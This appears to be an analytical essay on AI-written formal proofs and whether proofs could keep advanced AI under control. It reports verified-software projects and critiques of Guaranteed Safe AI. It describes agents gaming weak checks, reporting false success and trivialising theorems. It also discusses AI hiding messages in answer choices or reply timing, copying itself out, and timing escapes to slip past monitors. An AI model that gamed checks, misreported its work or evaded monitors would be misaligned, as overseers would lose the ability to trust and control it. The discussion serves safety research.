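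A score of 27 out of 43 would have seemed far too optimistic in 2023. By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) was using newly generated, much harder tasks to test its prover on problems the prover didn't already solve.

### Evidence from mathematics

AI has come further in pure mathematics. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, with a machine-checked Lean proof. The hypothesis said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and many results in computer science had assumed it.

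The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November and fills 175,187 files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all the files compile and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers also accepted the full proof. Such cross-checks are useful because Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through.

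A system that can do this can probably handle the individual steps of almost any software proof. But it is usually harder to state precisely what software should do than to state a famous theorem. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence whose meaning mathematicians have agreed on for over a century, while no comparable sentence defines what a web browser should do.

Even in mathematics, stating the theorem can go wrong. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of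 AI-written definitions that no one is known to have checked carefully.

Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power, so someone with a laptop may be unable to run a checker even if its code is short enough to read in an afternoon. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

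### Large verified programs

AI agents have now verified real software at a scale that people never managed by hand. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude agents working in parallel to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. The proof is now 1.6 million lines long and is written in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. People don't need to read most of it, because the final theorem is much simpler than the intermediate specifications, and mistakes in those don't matter as long as the final theorem still follows.

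CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine instructions, is another comparison. Its first verified version took about three person-years. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved a much larger recent version from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing the agents. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The agents had the original proofs to work from, so this doesn't show that they could verify a new compiler in six weeks. But one agent then improved the compiler so that the programs it compiled ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, and proved that it was still correct.

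The cost has fallen too. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports verifying a cryptographic library already in use, without changing its code, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. People first had to supply the top-level requirements and a set of trusted facts.

The widest effort so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs, which come to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), show that the programs exit normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. They apply to 239 entry points in the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes,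 on a mathematical model of the computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

"Doesn't crash" is a good requirement to start with because it means much the same thing for every library. But it leaves a lot out, since a library that opens every photograph upside down could still meet it.

### Signal

Tegmark's flagship project is to verify Signal, the encrypted messenger. In November 2025 he said that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were working on "the first ever formally verified messaging app". In April 2026, the foundation and Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, announced a public effort called Signal Shot (Bhargavan, 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*). Signal is also a partner in the effort, which aims to verify both the protocol, meaning the rules for exchanging keys and messages, and the Rust code that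 implements it. The first stage, according to slides on the project (Tegmark, 2026), is to build abstract models of the protocol and of an attacker, and to prove security properties about them.

Google DeepMind then did much of the same work in four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about libsignal, the code that implements Signal's protocol. The proofs show, for example, that stealing today's keys won't unlock old messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. They apply to the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

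People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. These are 250 times shorter than the proof but would fill a thick book. Ganglani (2026) reports in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that human experts reviewed every specification. The team also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each one broke a security theorem. This is a sensible test because a specification that was too weak might have let the bugs through.

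However, the Signal app as a whole isn't verified yet. The proofs cover a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one conversations, and they leave out key generation, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They also assume that the underlying cryptography is sound. Ganglani notes that nobody checked for crashes or memory leaks, or looked at the rest of the app. The proofs therefore don't rule out attacks that bypass the protocol, such as reading messages off the screen.

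### When AI writes the specification too

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifying and modelling are now the bottleneck. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a program into Lean, which led to 16 bug fixes. They agree that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't establish that the program is correct. The AI wrote both the model of the program and the requirements, and either could be wrong.

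CompCert4Lean nearly failed in this way. When the agents first translated CompCert's theorems, they reduced 1,091 of them to "True", which is trivial to prove, and the code still compiled. Other agents caught the problem by comparing the translation with the original, but a new program has no original to compare with.

Software can still contain errors after a proof succeeds. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder worked for only one of its possible settings, and a key-derivation function passed every check even though its parts were in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

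A requirement can also seem complete when it isn't. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a project that implements a widely used compression format in Lean and proves that decompressing a file always recovers the original. Users want that guarantee, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. AI agents do find loopholes like this. Lorica also mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests.

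In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted that formal verification would reach compilers, memory safety in Linux, and a whole chip by the end of 2027. The compiler prediction looks likely to come true after CompCert4Lean. Linux is a much bigger step because it has tens of millions of lines of code, though people can at least specify memory safety themselves. A verified chip would matter most for Tegmark's plan, which depends on hardware that enforces the rules. The Signal and Anthropic proofs assume, without proving it, that the processor works as its manual describes. But the manual for a modern processor runs to thousands of pages, and AI would probably write much of the formal version. Even a machine-checked proof gives only partial confidence if AI wrote part of the specification.

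## Would such proofs keep advanced AI under control?

Proofs that are easy to produce make software more reliable, but Tegmark wants to use them to control AI that is smarter than people. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether that would work. Nearly all the critics are responding to Tegmark's paper with Omohundro, or to the research that followed it, rather than to the TED talk.

### Networks too big to verify

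Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million software developers use. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle.

Researchers can prove things about much smaller networks by tracking the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. But the simplest version of the method tracks each neuron's range separately, so it can prove only that the result lies between −1 and 1. Over many layers, these overestimates can build up until the bounds are too wide to be useful.

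Hatfield-Dodds also warned against treating a computer's numbers as if they had unlimited precision. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, because the format has too few bits to store the extra 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic could therefore show that a program returns 1 when it actually returns 0.

Omohundro agrees that nobody is likely to verify today's large networks directly. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of this kind of research, he said this is why the proposal relies on "gatekeepers". These are proof checkers placed between the network and the world that let through only solutions with a valid proof.

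So the size of the networks doesn't rule out Tegmark's approach. Hatfield-Dodds's better objection is that ordinary code won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Companies would still want to use neural networks for those tasks, and someone would have to deal with their risks.

Tegmark answered in November 2025 with an analogy. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for his code and verify it rather than send him up to steer. This works well for rockets, whose motion follows a few equations, but less well for conversation, because nobody can write down the rules for a good one. Tegmark's conjecture that smarter networks can export more of their knowledge would solve this problem if it were true.

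Ammann partly concedes the point, saying the approach isn't promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used the most capable AIs only where they could verify the answers. Tegmark's argument that people can have most of the benefits without the danger depends heavily on that fraction, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

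### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) is one of the two critiques that Ammann mainly had in mind. Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

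Software's share of the problem would be different for AI. Software is most of the problem if the threat is an AI breaking into computers, but only a small part if the threat is an engineered virus.

The critics object most strongly to the virus example. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that an AI for designing molecules would produce a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

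Supporters have offered three easier versions:

- Omohundro would have a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences, and the DNA machine would refuse everything else.
- A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that it is enough to prove that a machine can't make certain known pathogens.
- Ammann would compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone.

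The first two are realistic because the machine only has to compare sequences with a list. But a list of known pathogens doesn't stop an AI that designs a new one, which is the scenario Tegmark and Omohundro set out to prevent. Omohundro's list would stop it, but every researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board. Ammann's test could catch new viruses without a list, but it would also block some useful gene therapies and miss viruses that attack crops. Ammann says the wider defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities. None of the three proves that a sequence is "safe for humans", so the critics are right about the original wording.

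Omohundro also replied to Dickson more generally, arguing that physicists already have equations that cover everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers have reliable simplified models for their own fields. He said nobody needs to verify an arbitrary system, because people can design systems to be easy to verify. Another participant objected that knowing the equations doesn't mean being able to use them. Someone who knew only particle physics, and had never seen water freeze, couldn't work out in practice how it freezes under pressure. Engineers get around such gaps with experiments and large safety margins.

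Omohundro is right about design. A bridge engineer only has to build for stronger winds than will ever come, not predict every gust. But unlike wind, a hostile AI would search for the design's weak points.

The most telling counter-example came from a commenter who likes proof-carrying code. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the programmer wants to prove that the program will never harm anyone else's computer. An old database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered bug that a particular series of ordinary requests will trigger. The proof would need to account for every such server and every bug in it.

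Proving that a system can't be attacked is therefore much easier than proving that it can't attack others. The natural response is to verify the server instead, and Omohundro told Dickson's readers that he focuses on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. This is sensible, but it protects people only as fast as they replace their old systems. Omohundro expects the transition to be very challenging and says it may involve loss of life.

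### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, gives the fullest answer to the problem of the physical world. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's proposed actions against both.

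Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank that must never go above 50°C. The engineers don't know exactly how fast the tank heats up, but they are confident it gains between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. If the tank is at 46°C and the AI tries to run the heater for a minute, the verifier allows it, because the temperature can't pass 49°C. At 48°C the verifier blocks it, because the temperature could reach 51°C.

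The world model here is imprecise but still correct. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation and considers it the main reply to Dickson, since verification doesn't require an exact model if the model allows for everything that could happen.

The proof fails if the model is wrong. If a fault makes the tank heat up by 5 degrees a minute, a minute of heating approved at 46°C ends at 51°C. Ammann would therefore add a monitor that compares the readings with the model. After half a minute the tank is at 48.5°C, but the model allows at most 47.5°C, so the monitor can hand control to a simple backup that turns off the heat.

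Dickson took supporters to be promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework doesn't rely on one, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic, but the limits have to be very low. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster and an AI takes it 1,000 times, disaster is almost certain. To keep the total risk under 1% across those 1,000 actions, the risk per action must average no more than about 0.001%.

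The framework also addresses the risk that an AI hides messages or harmful instructions in its work. If the AI may choose among 1,024 acceptable answers, it can send ten hidden bits through its choice. If people require a proof that only one answer is acceptable, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so its choice can send only one bit. A commenter noted that the AI could still signal through how long it takes to reply. The rule also excludes most creative work, because such work has many good answers.

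Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, wasn't persuaded. In a reply to Ammann, he called the research "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A model that allows for everything is easy to make by letting the tank be at any temperature, but then the verifier can never approve anything. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find models of complicated situations that are both safe and useful. He also said that a real guarantee would make planning for monitors pointless.

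The second complaint goes too far, because it makes sense to guard against a mistake in the model even when the proof is perfect. But it does suggest that "guaranteed" is the wrong word. The first complaint was fair when he made it, and the large verified programs of 2026 only partly address it. They show that AI can produce proofs about software, but people can describe a program's surroundings much more exactly than a city or a human body.

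Ammann's claims are also more modest than those in Tegmark's talk. She defends a way to contain AI that is dangerous but "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles". Tegmark offered proofs as a way to control superintelligence, which might well be able to discover and exploit such principles. If it could, it might find something the world model had left out.

### Will help from AI come in time?

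Dickson accepts that AI will get better at writing proofs but says the harder work comes earlier, when people model the world and specify what they want. Experts have already spent millions of hours on such models. If finishing this work requires a superintelligence, its help would come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro had the same worry about an AI that explains all its own knowledge.

Ammann thinks less capable AI can help enough. It could suggest parts of a model, or find surprising cases that a specification allows, while people review the results. She wouldn't automate the modelling completely, because a deceptive AI could put a mistake in the model.

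The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put this to a practical test with its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme originally planned to pay a team to train specialised AI for verification, but David Dalrymple, then its director and the lead author of the 2024 framework, dropped the idea. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he needed.

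In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, reported in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA had moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and verification. The tools include better ways for people to check specifications.

Her second reason for changing course was that timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and water systems.

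Cybersecurity is a good place to start because verification has already worked there. An American military research programme put verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann says the components withstood sustained attack by testers.

ARIA's first reason for the change supports Tegmark's case, since AI learned to write proofs faster than even a sympathetic expert had expected. The second weakens it, because his plan needs nearly everyone to refuse unproved programs, and ARIA, a government agency that shared his aims, no longer expects an agreement in time.

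### Tools, agents and the right machine

Tegmark says that people can get most of what they want from AI tools without building agents that pursue goals of their own. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the difference between tools and agents won't last, because someone will turn a powerful tool into an agent with a few lines of code. The code would run a loop that queries the tool for the best action and has a robot carry out the answer.

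This doesn't apply to every tool. A verified program that adds numbers will only add numbers, however often someone runs it. The danger is the general AI that writes such programs. That AI has to run somewhere even if nobody releases it, and anyone who stole it could put it in a loop.

Omohundro proposes putting the checks in the machines that the AI would use. A robot with a gatekeeper rejects any action that lacks a safety proof, whether the request comes from a person or a software loop. The specification has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. A hospital pump that gives a safe dose each time can still kill a patient if it gives 20 in an hour. Omohundro also worries that models small enough to run on phones may become capable of serious harm, which governments could not prevent by controlling large data centres.

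Even if the specification is complete, people need to know that the machine they are using matches the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that a chip could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The problem is worse for an AI service on the internet, because customers can't see what the provider is running.

Cryptography can solve part of this. A secure chip can sign a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, and a customer can compare that with the fingerprint of the program in the proof. As long as the chip reports the fingerprint correctly, the customer then knows which program is running. Ammann acknowledged that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware, and she wrote in her 2026 thesis that making proofs trustworthy across organisations needs further work. Dickson concludes that inspectors would have to examine the machines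 continually. Continual inspection seems possible for a few hundred large data centres, but not for every drone and DNA machine.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, treats such dependencies as a normal part of formal evidence and says that a proof is valuable partly because it makes them explicit. An engineer can read the list of assumptions and check the chip, but has no comparable list when a model has only passed its tests.

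### Proofs compared with testing

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the best recent evidence for Tegmark's complaint about testing. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR tended to agree, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

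Outside review improves this kind of evidence. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research, and then expected the company to revise the public version. But the reviewers were still judging the strength of an argument, and the same argument could be much weaker for a more capable model.

Tegmark is therefore right about the limits of testing, but a proof would not necessarily have done better. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models might work against the people using them, and nobody knows how to state that as a theorem about a large neural network. For now, imperfect tests are the only available evidence about a model's intentions.

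Proofs can do more to secure the systems around the model than to secure the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests verified network equipment that limits how much data an AI can send out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, it would need almost five and a half years to copy itself out. The limit would hold even if the model had hidden its intentions in every test, but it wouldn't stop a short message that persuaded an employee to carry the model out on a hard drive.

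The same agenda proposes verified logs, with guarantees that nobody has left out or altered any entries. These would also help testers such as METR, which could be more confident in a monitoring system if it knew the records were complete.

Another advantage of proof over testing is that it can rule out many attacks without anyone anticipating the specific method, as *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* points out. A tester has to think of the trick a superintelligence would use, while someone writing a specification only has to state what must not happen. That is still hard, but people can do it without being smarter than the AI.

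Recent work mostly concerns this narrower use. In a 2026 report, the research organisation RAND asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). In a related project, the verification company Galois set out to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of code that set up each session in WireGuard, Linux's code for encrypted connections. If the attempt fails, the team will record exactly where the tools or the AI fell short. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that a well-secured power grid might make it harder for an escaped AI to take over.

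Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both want a portfolio of methods, so they disagree mainly about how much of it should be formal verification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise lists proofs as one type of evidence for a developer's safety argument, alongside others such as expert judgement. In June, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI and said that it supports monitoring and updating AI systems throughout their use. Tegmark and Omohundro had used a different theorem of Gödel's to argue that proof was the only path.

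A portfolio of safeguards works best when its parts fail for different reasons. Suppose a monitor misses one escape attempt in ten, and a verified barrier has a gap that lets one in ten through. If the failures are unrelated, one attempt in 100 gets past both. An AI that knew about the gap could succeed much more often by waiting to use it until the monitor was likely to miss the attempt.
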